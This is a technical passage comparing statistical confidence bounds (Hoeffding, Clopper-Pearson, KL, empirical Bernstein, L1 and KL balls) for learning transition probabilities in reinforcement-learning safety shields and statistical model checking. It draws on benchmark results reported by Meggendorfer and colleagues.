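Many safe actions have no recorded failures, although the graph shows that a failure is possible. Such an action passes after ln(2/share)/(2θ²) tries with Hoeffding's inequality, and after ln(2/share)/(−ln(1 − θ)) tries with Clopper-Pearson or KL. The second number is close to ln(2/share)/θ when θ is small.

| Threshold θ | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper-Pearson or KL |
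|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 162 | 160 | 58 |
| 0.05 | 2,580 | 636 | 252 |
| 0.01 | 64,496 | 3,173 | 1,284 |
| 0.001 | about 6.4 million | 31,717 | 12,893 |

For a small threshold θ, Hoeffding needs about 1/(2θ) times as much data as Clopper-Pearson, or 50 times as much at a 1% threshold. This ratio doesn't depend on each transition's share of the confidence budget, so it is the same in a model with ten transitions as in one with a million.

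In the Pac-Man maze of Galesloot and colleagues, a hazard that never occurred needed about 80,000 samples to meet the 1% threshold. Clopper-Pearson would lower this to about 1,600. If every pair needed that many, the dataset would shrink from about 38 billion steps to about 750 million, which is still large. Switching formulas would remove far more data than any plausible change in how the shield divides its budget. The shield would also have to stop centring its intervals on smoothed estimates, because Clopper-Pearson works from the raw counts.

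Failures in the sample raise the number of tries required only gradually. An action with one failure needs about 1,565 tries to meet the 1% threshold, compared with 1,284 for an action with none. If an action's true failure rate is 0.5% and the data match it exactly, the action meets the threshold after about 8,300 tries with the KL interval and about 258,000 with Hoeffding's. Every method needs more data as the true rate approaches the threshold, because the two numbers become harder to tell apart.

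These methods need the same correction for a random n as Hoeffding's inequality. If the largest possible n is 10,000, the number of failure-free tries needed at the 1% threshold rises from 1,284 to about 2,200 for Clopper-Pearson, and from about 64,500 to about 110,500 for Hoeffding.

### Why the published comparison shows a smaller gain

Meggendorfer and colleagues reported much smaller savings. They took reachability problems from a standard collection of verification benchmarks, added a model of a Mars rover, and divided a confidence budget of 0.1 equally among all transitions. They then calculated how many samples each method would need to shrink every interval to a chosen width. In every model, Hoeffding needed more samples than either Clopper-Pearson or the corrected Wilson interval, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44 and about 1.3 on average.

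These figures are so low because the calculation fixes the number of samples before anyone sees the data. It has to allow for the most awkward outcome, and Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that all three intervals are widest when exactly half the samples are successes. At that point the variance really is 0.25, so Hoeffding's assumption about the variance costs nothing. The remaining saving comes from Hoeffding's exponential bound lying somewhat above the true tail of the distribution. For narrow intervals, Wilson's advantage approaches

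2 ln(2 / share) / z²

This ratio falls towards 1 as the share shrinks. It is about 1.9 for a single 95% interval, which matches the sample counts Budde and colleagues give for a half-width of 0.01, 18,445 for Hoeffding and 9,701 for Clopper-Pearson. In the reference case, with 10,000 intervals, the ratio is about 1.24. The benchmarks follow the same pattern, with a factor of 1.44 for the smallest model (52 transitions) and 1.20 for the largest (about 299,000).

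The choice of inequality matters little in large models when the task is to learn every transition to a fixed precision, as it was in the comparison. A threshold shield has a narrower task. It needs a low upper bound on the chance of hitting a building, but it can accept a vague estimate of how often the wind pushes the drone left instead of right if both cells are safe. For the transition into a building, the success-failure split is far from even, and the factor is 50 at a 1% threshold and about 10 at 5%.

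In an appendix, Meggendorfer and colleagues also compared the methods at a success rate of one in ten, where Clopper-Pearson needed fewer samples than the corrected Wilson interval, the reverse of the result at one half. They therefore recommended Clopper-Pearson for rates close to 0 or 1. Budde and colleagues now recommend it for estimating probabilities in general and advise against using Hoeffding's bound at all. But in their survey, only five of the eight statistical model checking tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default, and three of those five used Hoeffding's bound.

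### The dispute over Bernstein bounds

Meggendorfer and colleagues also considered Bennett's inequality and its simpler, slightly weaker relative, Bernstein's inequality, but rejected both. Each formula contains the variance p(1 − p), which is unknown when p is being estimated. Substituting the maximum variance, 0.25, is safe, but it gives a wider interval than Hoeffding's unless the allowed error probability exceeds about 0.69, which is too high to accept. Budde and colleagues make the same argument for expected rewards.

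The argument is correct for bounds that use the maximum variance, but Maurer and Pontil's bound uses the sample variance. Meggendorfer and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind eventually beat Hoeffding's, though only when p is away from one half and, in practice, only for large n. For the rare failures that matter to a shield, n doesn't have to be very large. At the reference share, the empirical Bernstein bound overtakes Hoeffding's after about 160 tries if none of them failed, about 250 if 1% failed and about 1,060 if 10% failed. If 50% failed, it never does.

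Even so, their practical conclusion holds for a single transition. Clopper-Pearson is designed for yes-or-no outcomes like this one, and its upper bound is lower than the empirical Bernstein bound in every column of the tables above.

Proofs in reinforcement learning theory often bound the average value, or average risk, of the next state instead of each transition probability. The next state's value or risk can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so Clopper-Pearson does not apply. The KL bound still does, but it treats every draw as if it were 0 or 1 and so overstates the variance. Suppose an action has a dozen successors, all with a known risk of 2%, and the data contain 10,000 tries. The sample variance is zero because every successor has the same risk. The upper bound on the average risk is 0.045 with Hoeffding, 0.028 with KL and 0.023 with empirical Bernstein. In a learned model, the successors'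 risks are themselves estimated from the same data, and much of the work in such proofs is handling that dependence.

Errors also add up over a run. Suppose a fixed policy runs for 100 steps and ends in a violation with probability r = 1%. During a run, the probability of a violation changes from step to step until it reaches 0 or 1. The variances of these changes, averaged over all runs, add up to r(1 − r), or about 0.01, however many steps there are, so most steps must have a very small variance. Hoeffding's margin for each step is as wide as if the variance were 0.25. With a million samples per pair and the reference share, the 100 Hoeffding margins add up to about 0.25, while the empirical Bernstein margins add up to less than 0.01, ignoring some smaller corrections.

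With 1,000 samples per pair, both sums exceed 1, so neither gives any information about a probability. The empirical Bernstein sum is about 3.3, nearly all of it from the term that accounts for error in the estimated variance. That term shrinks faster than the rest as the data grow, so theorists can ignore it, but it is too large to ignore at 1,000 samples. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice there for individual transitions.

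### Spending the whole share on one end

All the calculations so far split the share of the confidence budget equally between the interval's lower and upper bounds, but a shield that only has to avoid failure gains nothing from a lower bound on the failure probability.

The same asymmetry appears in learning from a fixed dataset. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, analyse a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value. They prove that the loss compared with the best option is at most

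(the smallest value, over all options, of shortfall + underestimate) + (the largest overestimate of any option)

where the shortfall is how much worse an option truly is than the best one. A single badly overestimated option can therefore cause a large loss. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option escapes them. Their theorem is about reward, but a shield faces a similar situation. One action whose risk it understates can cause an accident, whereas an action whose risk it overstates costs the agent nothing if an equally good alternative remains.

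With two successors, one unsafe and one safe, the worst-case risk depends only on the upper end of the unsafe one's interval. The designer can give that end the whole share, which replaces ln(2/share) with ln(1/share) in every formula and lowers the logarithm by ln 2, or about 0.69. In the reference case the logarithm falls from 12.90 to 12.21, and the number of failure-free tries needed at the 1% threshold falls from 1,284 to 1,215. That is a reduction of about 5%, with no extra computation. The reduction would be about 19% for a single interval with a share of 0.05, so, like Wilson's advantage, it shrinks as the budget is divided further.

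The designer has to know in advance which successor is riskier. This is clear when one successor is unsafe, because an unsafe state has the maximum risk of 1. But if the successors are ordinary cells to the left and right of the drone, their risks come from value iteration on the same data. A designer who waits to see which cell looks worse before bounding its probability from above could end up using either end of the interval, so the chances of error for the two ends add up and the saving disappears.

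With three or more successors, even the order of the risks doesn't determine which ends of the intervals matter, because that also depends on the data. The worked example in the first section had successors with risks of 0, 0.2 and 1. Its worst case used the lower end for the safest successor (0.5), the upper end for the riskiest (0.15) and neither end for the middle one. If the interval for the safest successor had started at 0.3, the middle successor would have reached its upper end of 0.4 before the safest reached its lower end.

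A designer can still use only the upper ends. The guarantee holds because, with the promised probability, every true probability is at or below its upper end. Without a lower end, the safest successor's probability can fall until the other successors reach their upper ends. In the example it falls to 0.45, which raises the worst-case risk from 0.22 to 0.23, not counting the effect of the slightly narrower intervals. Using only the lower ends is much worse, because all the unassigned probability goes to the riskiest successor. Its probability reaches 0.40, and the worst-case risk is 0.42.

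The loss from using only the upper ends of the intervals grows with the number of successors. If a state-action pair has 16 successors, the probability of the safest one can fall below its estimate by the sum of the other 15 half-widths, whereas its own interval would limit the drop to one half-width. Using only upper ends reduces each logarithm by ln 2, but that can't make up for the loss unless the other 15 successors are nearly as safe.

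## A state-action pair with many possible successors

Each interval so far covers the probability of one successor, although the probabilities of a pair's successors must sum to 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues' smallest example is a possibly loaded six-sided die, modeled as an MDP with one state, one action (throw) and six successors. A designer can split the pair's part of the confidence budget among six intervals, one for each face, or use all of it for one region, a set of distributions over all six faces that contains the true distribution with the required probability.

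The calculations below use a model with 250 states and four actions per state, which makes 1,000 state-action pairs. With δ = 0.05, each pair gets a budget of 0.00005, however many successors it has. Each pair has 1,000 samples. If every pair had ten successors, the model would have 10,000 transitions, as in the reference case.

### The L1 ball

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. An L1 ball contains every distribution within a distance ε of the observed frequencies. Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved in a 2003 Hewlett-Packard technical report that, for k successors and n independent samples,

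P(L1 distance ≥ ε) ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) × exp(−nε²/2)

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality and another union bound. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of successors, such as the even faces of the die. Leaving out the empty group and the complete one, there are 2ᵏ − 2 groups, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for each. The single share is therefore still divided, among 62 groups for a die and about 10¹⁵ for a pair with 50 successors. If b is the pair's budget, the radius of the ball is

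ε = √( 2 ln((2ᵏ − 2) / b) / n )

Each extra successor adds about 0.69 to the logarithm in the ball's radius, so the radius grows roughly in proportion to √k when the number of successors k is large. With separate intervals, each extra successor adds only about 1/k to the logarithm. When there are two successors, the ball coincides with Hoeffding's interval, as Meggendorfer and colleagues point out.

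The L1 ball also contains distributions that the data rule out. Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2010), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, noted that a distribution in the ball can give probability zero to a transition that has already occurred. Suppose a pair has 50 successors, of which 49 are safe and equally common in the data and one is a hazard that never occurred. The ball lets the opponent move 0.149 of the probability to the hazard. In doing so, the opponent can set the probability of seven safe successors to zero, though each occurred about 20 times.

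### The KL ball

Filippi and colleagues proposed a different region for their learning algorithm, KL-UCRL. Their algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it plans with the most rewarding model in the region. A shield needs the most dangerous one, but the calculation is the same with risks in place of values. Their region contains every distribution p for which

n × [sum over successors of p̂ ln(p̂/p)] ≤ t

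where p̂ is the observed frequency. This extends the Bernoulli KL interval from two outcomes to k. It can't delete a successor that has occurred, because the divergence would then be infinite. On two standard test problems, KL-UCRL performed significantly better than UCRL2, its predecessor with L1 balls, although the proved guarantees for the two are similar.

The size of the region depends on the radius t, and later work has reduced it a great deal. The bound that Filippi and colleagues used holds at every time step up to a limit, but it multiplies a logarithm by the number of states. Even with 50 successors in place of the number of states, it requires a radius of about 1,040 for a limit of 10,000 steps. Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, proved that for a fixed n and t > k − 1

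P(n × divergence ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t) × (e × t / (k − 1))ᵏ⁻¹

Dividing the pair's budget by 10,000 to cover every possible n, as in the earlier corrections, gives a radius of about 106.

If n is fixed, Agrawal's radius for 50 successors is 87. The classical "method of types", which counts all the frequency tables that n samples could produce, gives 205. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) refines that method and reduces the radius to about 112. *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (Guo and Richardson, 2020) derives a bound that is always tighter than Agrawal's, about 85 here, but finding its radius takes a numerical search. Large-sample theory suggests that the radius could fall to about 49, so even the best of these bounds is looser than necessary.

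### Comparing the regions for 2, 6 and 50 successors

Suppose some of a pair's successors are hazards with a risk of 1, and the rest are completely safe. None of the hazards occurred in the 1,000 samples, and the safe successors were equally common. The table gives the largest total probability of reaching a hazard that each region allows. (With two successors, one interval fixes both probabilities, so it gets the pair's whole budget.)

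| Region | k = 2, 1 hazard | k = 6, 1 hazard | k = 6, 3 hazards | k = 50, 1 hazard | k = 50, 25 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.236 | 0.085 | 1 |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.360 |
| L1 ball | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| KL ball | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

With a single hazard, separate Clopper-Pearson intervals are the best choice at every k, and their advantage over the KL ball grows with the number of successors. The balls have to cover errors in every group of successors at once, which is unnecessary if only one successor is dangerous.

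The ranking of the methods changes when many successors are dangerous. With separate intervals, the opponent can raise the probabilities of all 25 hazards to their upper limits at once, although so many errors in the same direction would be extremely unlikely. A ball limits the total deviation from the estimated distribution, so the KL ball allows less than a quarter of the hazard probability that Clopper-Pearson intervals allow. Hoeffding intervals give no information in this case.

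A designer who doesn't know which case applies can give half the pair's budget to Clopper-Pearson intervals and half to a KL ball, then keep only the distributions that satisfy both. These distributions allow a hazard probability of about 0.015 with one hazard and 0.083 with 25.

### Turning one choice into a chain

The L1 ball works best when a state-action pair has two successors, and a modeller can reduce any pair to two successors by adding intermediate states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) uses this to improve guarantees for offline reinforcement learning.

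For the die, the first choice is between "one" and "anything else". "Anything else" leads to an auxiliary state, where the choice is between "two" and "anything higher", and so on until the choice between five and six. A pair with k successors needs k − 2 auxiliary states, which take no time and give no reward. If p₁ is the probability of a one and p₂ the probability of a two, the second choice yields a two with probability p₂/(1 − p₁). Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives (1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₁) = p₂, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

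The same relabelling works for the data. A throw that lands on three becomes three records: not a one, not a two, and a three. This adds no information, and later choices in the chain have fewer samples because a throw only reaches them if it hasn't already stopped. If 1,000 throws land 200 times on each of the first five faces and never on six, the five choices have 1,000, 800, 600, 400 and 200 samples.

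Wienhöft and colleagues apply the idea to SPIBB, the algorithm that copies the baseline policy wherever data are scarce. Its guarantee says that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most a chosen loss. The number of samples a pair needs before the algorithm may depart from the baseline is proportional to a logarithm. For S states and A actions, the two versions are

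standard: ln( 2 × S × A × 2ˢ / δ )

two-successor: ln( 8 × S² × A² / δ )

The standard version contains 2ˢ because, without a known graph, any state could be a successor. Its sample requirement therefore grows linearly with the number of states, while the new version's grows logarithmically.

The worked example by Wienhöft and colleagues has four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, values of at most 1, an allowed loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.1. With 100 states, their formulas give about 100 million samples per state-action pair for the standard version and 21 million for the new one. This is a 4.8-fold saving, and the saving reaches tenfold only at about 250 states, although they describe it as tenfold at around a hundred. Another version, based on the beta distribution, lowers the requirement to about 16 million. It assumes that all values of an unknown probability are equally likely beforehand,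 so its guarantee is weaker than coverage for every value.

None of these numbers is practical, as Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments they instead picked a sample threshold for standard SPIBB, calculated the loss it guaranteed, and gave the new versions the smaller thresholds that guaranteed the same loss. In a gridworld with 25 states, the beta version needed about half as much data as standard SPIBB to begin improving on the baseline.

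Much of the saving from auxiliary states disappears when the graph is known, as it is for most shields. If every pair in the 100-state example has four known successors, the factor 2ˢ becomes 2⁴, and the standard requirement falls to about 15 million samples with or without auxiliary states.

A shield also has to handle small counts more carefully than the proof for SPIBB does. That proof applies the L1 bound only to the first choice of each chain. It treats the auxiliary states as places where the policy follows the baseline, and it doesn't bound the estimation error there. A shield needs a valid interval for every choice in the chain. Within one chain, separate intervals are valid because the samples that reach a given choice are still independent draws from one distribution, a fact that Agrawal's proof also uses.

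The wide intervals at the end of the chain matter less than their width suggests, because an error there has an effect only if the agent gets that far. The order of the successors still makes a difference. With KL intervals and the counts above, the largest probability for the unseen six is 0.020 if it comes last in the chain and 0.012 if it comes first. Wienhöft and colleagues leave the order open because their formula depends only on the number of states, which the order doesn't change.

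Other arrangements can give much tighter bounds than a chain. If the first choice separates the three hazards from the three safe faces, one interval bounds the hazards together, and the upper bound on their total probability falls from 0.037 to 0.012. For 25 hazards among 50 successors, it falls from 0.360 to 0.014. The designer has to fix the grouping before seeing the data, which is easy for states the specification lists as unsafe but harder for states that are dangerous only because of where they lead.

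### Bounding only the expected risk

The shield doesn't need the full distribution. A designer can bound the average risk of the next state directly, as in the proofs in the previous section. Each pair then needs only one share, and the margin is Hoeffding's usual half-width, which doesn't depend on k. In the example it is 0.073 whether the pair has two successors or 50. If the risks of the successors were known, a KL bound on the mean would give 0.011 in every column of the table. Buckman and colleagues use the Hoeffding version for rewards, and note that bounding the transition probabilities instead would widen the margin by a factor of about the square root of the number of states.

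Hoeffding's inequality requires the successors' risks to be fixed before anyone looks at the samples, but value iteration computes them from those same samples. An adversarial example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a pair has 50 equally likely successors, and someone who has seen the 1,000 samples assigns a risk of 0 to every successor that came up more often than expected and 1 to the others. In a typical dataset, the observed average risk is then about 0.088 below the true one. This is more than the margin of 0.073, which should fail in at most one in 20,000 datasets when the risks are fixed in advance. Value iteration doesn't choose risks to produce such an error, but a proof has to rule out that its risks do so by coincidence.

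Buckman and colleagues define their margin to hold for every possible value function at once, but their Hoeffding step covers only a function fixed in advance. This mismatch doesn't matter for a single policy chosen beforehand, because their proof uses the policy's true values, which don't depend on the data. A learning algorithm, however, chooses its policy from the data, and covering all 4²⁵⁰ deterministic policies of the example model with a union bound would raise the margin from 0.073 to 0.42.

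One less demanding remedy is to split the samples into separate batches, one for each step of a finite horizon, so that the risks at later steps come from different data. With a 20-step horizon, each batch has 50 samples per pair, and the margin rises to 0.37.

Another remedy, leave-one-out analysis, builds a copy of the model in which one state has a fixed risk. The other risks in the copy don't depend on that state's samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The proof repeats this for a fine grid of fixed risks, one of which must be close to the risk that value iteration computed. A grid of 1,000 values raises the margin only to about 0.095.

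A shield can also apply the inequality to the true risks, which are unknown but don't depend on the data. With high probability, an action's true risk is at most the observed average of its successors' true risks, plus the margin. The shield replaces the unknown risks with its own upper bounds, which can only raise the average. It starts with every bound at 1 and repeats the calculation from state to state. This needs no extra samples and, over an unlimited horizon, uses only one share of the confidence budget per state-action pair.

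The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one from intervals for the whole model. Under it, each permitted action has some continuation that is safe enough, but the continuation the shield would choose may not be. Certifying the shield's choice requires leave-one-out analysis, separate batches or a region.

Expected-risk bounds have another disadvantage over long horizons because their margins add up from step to step, and twenty margins of 0.073 sum to more than 1. With a region, the opponent gains nothing by moving probability between equally risky successors. The shield can recover part of this advantage by capping each action's bound at that of its riskiest successor. It can also use KL or empirical Bernstein margins.

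### The cost of finding the worst case

Robust value iteration has to find the worst distribution for every pair in every sweep, so the region also has to be easy to search. For intervals, the quick method from the first section is enough. Searching an L1 ball takes about as little computation, because the opponent just moves ε/2 of the probability from the safest successors to the riskiest one. The two constraints can be combined, so that the opponent moves at most ε/2 in total and keeps each successor's probability within its interval.

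For a KL ball, Filippi and colleagues reduce the search to an equation with one unknown, which Newton's method solves in a few iterations. They describe the total computation as comparable to UCRL2's. Combining a KL ball with intervals takes more computation, since each pair then requires solving a small convex optimisation problem. A chain of two-way choices requires only picking one of two interval ends at each state, but the model has many more states. An expected-risk bound requires no search.

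Clopper-Pearson intervals are the best default when a state-action pair has few successors and only one or two are dangerous, because they are narrow and take little computation to search. The KL ball takes more computation, but it is worth using when a pair has dozens of successors, including many dangerous ones that the designer can't group in advance.

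## Verification benchmarks in which some transitions need no budget

Every method described so far spends part of the confidence budget on every state-action pair. Meggendorfer and colleagues also looked for pairs that need less of the budget, or none, because the known graph fixes their probabilities or makes them irrelevant. They tested these savings on the same benchmarks they used to test their intervals. Most of these benchmarks come from the PRISM suite and model network protocols, games and other systems that involve chance.

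The task in these benchmarks differs from a shield's. Each benchmark has a set of target states, and the algorithm has to bound the value of the initial state, which is the highest probability of reaching a target from there under any policy. The values of other states matter only if they affect the initial state's value.

### Pairs with one or two successors

If an action has only one possible successor, that transition has probability 1 and needs neither data nor budget. Such actions are common in the benchmarks. In the model of a protocol for FireWire cables, the 16,671 state-action pairs have 1.06 successors on average (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*). At most about 6% of the pairs therefore have more than one successor.

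A state-action pair with two successors needs one confidence interval instead of two, because the probabilities sum to 1 and an interval for one gives an interval for the other. This doesn't extend to three successors, because the margin for the third probability would be the sum of the other two margins.

If every pair has two successors, this halves the number of intervals. In the reference case, that saves about 5% of the samples, as much as using the whole share for one end of an interval.

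### Multiplying the confidence of independent pairs

The union bound adds up the error probabilities of all the pairs. Different pairs have independent samples, however, so if each of D pairs has an error probability of e, all of them are right with probability (1 − e)ᴰ. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

e = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/D)

The intervals within one pair aren't independent, so they still have to divide e by the union bound.

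The gain is tiny at any model size. As D grows, the ratio of e to the union bound's δ/D approaches −ln(1 − δ)/δ, which is 1.054 for δ = 0.1, so the logarithm falls by only about 0.05. In the benchmarks the logarithm ranges from 6.9 for the smallest model to 15.6 for the largest, so the number of samples should fall by factors of about 1.007 and 1.003, exactly the factors the paper reports. In the reference case, where δ is 0.05, the number of failure-free tries needed at a 1% threshold falls from 1,284 to 1,281.

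The product rule also needs care when the data come from complete runs, because the outcomes at one pair affect how often the agent reaches another, which can make the errors of their intervals dependent. Intervals that hold for every n at once avoid this, because whether one fails depends only on the pair's own draws.

### States that the graph settles

Suppose the target is a charging dock, and a robot next to it has an action that always enters the dock. That state's value is 1, so the algorithm can ignore the robot's other actions there, however uncertain their outcomes. A state has a value of 0 if no path leads from it to a target, and a program can find all such states from the graph before sampling begins.

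An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Two rooms joined by a sticky door are an example. Each push opens the door with an unknown probability above zero, so an agent that keeps pushing eventually gets through, however small that probability is. Both rooms therefore have the same value, that of the best exit from the pair. The algorithm can treat them as one state and estimate transition probabilities only for the actions that lead out. It can also merge in any state from which the agent can't avoid entering the component.

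### Chains and fragments merged into one step

A fragment is a group of states that the algorithm replaces with a single step. In the paper's example, the group has one entrance and two exits, and the agent has a real choice in only one state, between two actions. The transitions inside the group have more than ten probabilities to estimate. But the value depends only on which exit the agent takes, so the algorithm can estimate just two, the probability that each action leads to the first exit.

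To produce one sample of a merged step, the agent fixes its choices for the whole fragment, enters, and continues until it leaves. Each combination of choices counts as a separate action, so the number of probabilities is at most

entries × (the product of the numbers of actions in each state) × exits

This number grows quickly, reaching 2,048 for a fragment with ten states, two actions per state, one entry and two exits. If each action has two successors, the fragment has only 40 separate transitions. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore merge a fragment only if doing so lowers the count. They also tried every strongly connected component, a group of states that can all reach one another, and found none worth merging.

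The simplest fragment is a chain, which is one state with a single way in. For example, suppose an action lands a drone on a ledge 10% of the time. The drone has only one action on the ledge, and it falls 10% of the time. In 1,000 tries, it lands on the ledge 100 times and falls 10 times. With the reference share, the upper ends of the two Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.150 and 0.295, and their product is 0.044. A single interval for 10 falls in 1,000 tries has an upper end of 0.033.

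Merging can increase the number of steps needed to collect samples when a fragment contains loops. Suppose a corridor of 20 cells ends in two doors, and in every cell the agent either moves on or returns to the start, with equal probability. The agent takes about two million steps on average to reach the doors, which gives only one sample of the merged step. If the system can be started in any cell, 20,000 steps are enough to sample each cell 1,000 times. Chains and other fragments without loops don't have this problem.

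### How much each saving reduced the data

The first test used the worst-case calculation that Meggendorfer and colleagues used to compare intervals, with the equal Hoeffding split as the baseline. The table shows the factor by which each saving reduced the number of samples required, across 26 versions of nine models.

| Saving | Smallest factor | Average | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successors | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
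| Independent pairs | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| End components | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Chains | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All of these, with Wilson intervals | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| All of these, for one given target | 1.60 | 90.59 | 1,579 |

The baseline already leaves out pairs with a single successor, so the first row measures only the saving for pairs with two successors. For end components, the average in the paper's summary is 1.00, but the results for the individual versions average 1.04. Only the Mars rover model has end components of more than one state, and its two versions gained factors of 1.43 and 1.61.

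Chains and end components help most because they remove whole pairs and all the samples those pairs would have needed. The first two savings only give the remaining intervals larger shares of the budget. The average of 1.75 also includes the gain from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the corrected Wilson interval. Without that gain, the structural savings average about 1.35.

In the last row, the algorithm is also given the target, so it can drop every probability that can't affect the value. The average of 90.59 is misleading because the median is only about 5. One version of a Pac-Man model (unrelated to the maze of Galesloot and colleagues) has the factor of 1,579, and without it the average would be 31.

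### From 2 to 134 times fewer runs

In the second test, Meggendorfer and colleagues simulated complete runs of each of nine benchmarks, starting from the initial state and taking random actions. The baseline computed an interval for the value from these runs. The researchers then gave the same runs, a few at a time, to an algorithm with all the savings until its interval was at least as narrow as the baseline's.

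| Benchmark | Width of the baseline's interval | Runs, baseline | Runs, all savings | Reduction in runs | Worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire_dl | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 | 101 |
| mer (Mars rover) | 0.556 | 77,400 | 41,662 | 2 | 5 |
| consensus | 0.338 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 | 2 |
| wlan | 0.724 | 79,680 | 5,859 | 14 | 4 |
| wlan_dl | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 | 5 |
| csma | 0.111 | 9,240 | 637 | 15 | 56 |
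| pacman | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 | 122 |
| zeroconf | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 | 3 |
| zeroconf_dl | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 | 47 |

The last column gives the factor from the first test for the same model and target. This factor does not reliably predict the reduction in runs. Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest three reasons: real probabilities are often far from one half, runs from the initial state seldom reach some parts of a model, and errors in single transitions combine differently along different paths. They could not determine how much each reason contributes.

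Larger shares of the budget alone can't explain the biggest reductions. The zeroconf_dl model of a protocol for choosing network addresses has 2,038 random transitions. Even if all but one of them needed no budget, the logarithm would fall only from 10.6 to 3.0, which would reduce the number of runs by a factor of 3.5. Most of the factor of 134 must come from narrower intervals for probabilities far from one half, and from intervals that disappear altogether. A pair that the runs seldom reach has a very wide interval, and all that uncertainty enters the baseline's answer. If the graph makes the pair irrelevant, the width of its interval no longer matters.

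The wlan model shows the effect of probabilities far from one half. Most of its random actions choose among 16 equally likely successors, so the variance of each outcome is about 0.059 instead of 0.25. Wilson's interval narrows as the variance falls, but Hoeffding's doesn't. This can account for a further factor of up to about four, which is roughly the gap between the 4 in the last column and the 14 in the simulation.

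The opposite happened in firewire_dl. The first test counted the samples of every pair separately, so dropping irrelevant pairs saved nearly all the samples. When the samples come from simulated runs, the runs pass through those pairs anyway, so dropping them frees only their shares of the budget. The remaining factor of 2.3 is about what larger shares and a better inequality can provide.

Pac-Man appears to have had only one two-way choice left, since a single 90% Wilson interval from 99 samples is about 0.17 wide, almost exactly the width in the table.

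Some of the matched intervals are too wide to be useful, such as the one for wlan_dl, which covers 91% of the possible range. The improved algorithm checked its interval repeatedly, used the whole budget for each check, and stopped at the first interval that was narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues show that this can invalidate the guarantee, so a sound algorithm would need somewhat more runs than the table shows.

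Merging states also speeds up the computation. For wlan_dl, the largest model in the second test, it fell from 2,502 seconds to 13.

### Which savings a shield can use

The paper doesn't apply its savings to shields, so the following is a separate analysis. A threshold shield needs a bound on the risk of every action in every state the agent may meet. In the Pac-Man benchmark, a single interval may bound the chance of a crash from the initial state, but a shield also needs a bound on the risk of each possible turn when a ghost is two cells away.

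The savings for state-action pairs with one or two successors carry over in full, because they depend on the transition probabilities, not on how the algorithm uses them. The product rule also carries over, but its gain is negligible.

The saving is smaller for states whose value the graph alone determines. Suppose a drone only has to avoid buildings and has a hover action that always keeps it in place. Every cell outside the buildings then has a risk of 0, however the wind affects the other actions. The paper's method would ignore those other actions because they can't change the state's value. But the shield has to decide whether to allow them, and without an estimate it would have to assume their worst-case risk.

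A state-action pair needs no share of a shield's confidence budget if the graph shows that all its successors have the same risk, because every distribution over them then gives the same result. Suppose the drone patrols a yard of 100 cells with four moves in each, every move has three possible successors, and only 50 of the 400 moves can hit a building. The other 350 need no data, and each of the 50 needs only an upper bound on its crash probability. With δ = 0.05, the number of intervals falls from 1,200 to 50, and the number of failure-free tries each risky move needs at a 1% threshold falls from 1,073 to 688. More importantly, the shield allows the 350 harmless moves from the first day, when a shield with an interval for every transition would block many of them for lack of samples.

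The same idea works without a perfectly safe hover action. The algorithm starts with all states that aren't bad and repeatedly deletes any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, until nothing changes. From the states that are left, the agent can avoid bad states with certainty, so their risk is 0. If a motor can fail in any state, no states are left and the saving disappears.

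Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use knowledge of the task to reduce what their shield has to learn, by estimating only the probabilities relevant to the safety specification. For example, if a drone also collects parcels that appear at random, its shield doesn't need an estimate of how often they appear.

If an end component contains no bad state, the agent can stay in it forever. For a shield that only has to avoid bad states, every action that keeps the agent inside therefore has a risk of 0. With a reach-avoid specification, all states in the component have the same best chance of success, but the shield then allows every action inside it equally, so the agent may never leave. With a step limit, the best chance of success can differ between states in the component. For example, with two steps left, it is higher in a room next to the goal than in a room three doors away.

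A shield can use chains and fragments only where the agent has no decision to make inside them. In the ledge example, the single interval for the first action has an upper end of 0.033, so a shield with a 5% threshold allows that action. If the drone had a choice of actions on the ledge, the shield would also have to check each of them there. It should block an action that makes the drone fall 10% of the time, even though the risk from the starting point is only 1%. Merging the two steps would remove the state where the shield has to block that action.

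A designer can keep both kinds of interval, using the merged ones to judge earlier actions and the separate ones to make decisions inside the fragment. Even if this doubles the number of intervals from 10,000 to 20,000, each Hoeffding interval widens by less than 3%.

Merging has another difficulty when the dataset is fixed. Suppose the old policy chose among several actions on the ledge, and the designer wants to know the risk, measured from the start, of taking one of them. Discarding the runs in which the policy chose another action would remove only runs that reached the ledge, so the ledge would look rarer than it is and the first action would look too safe.

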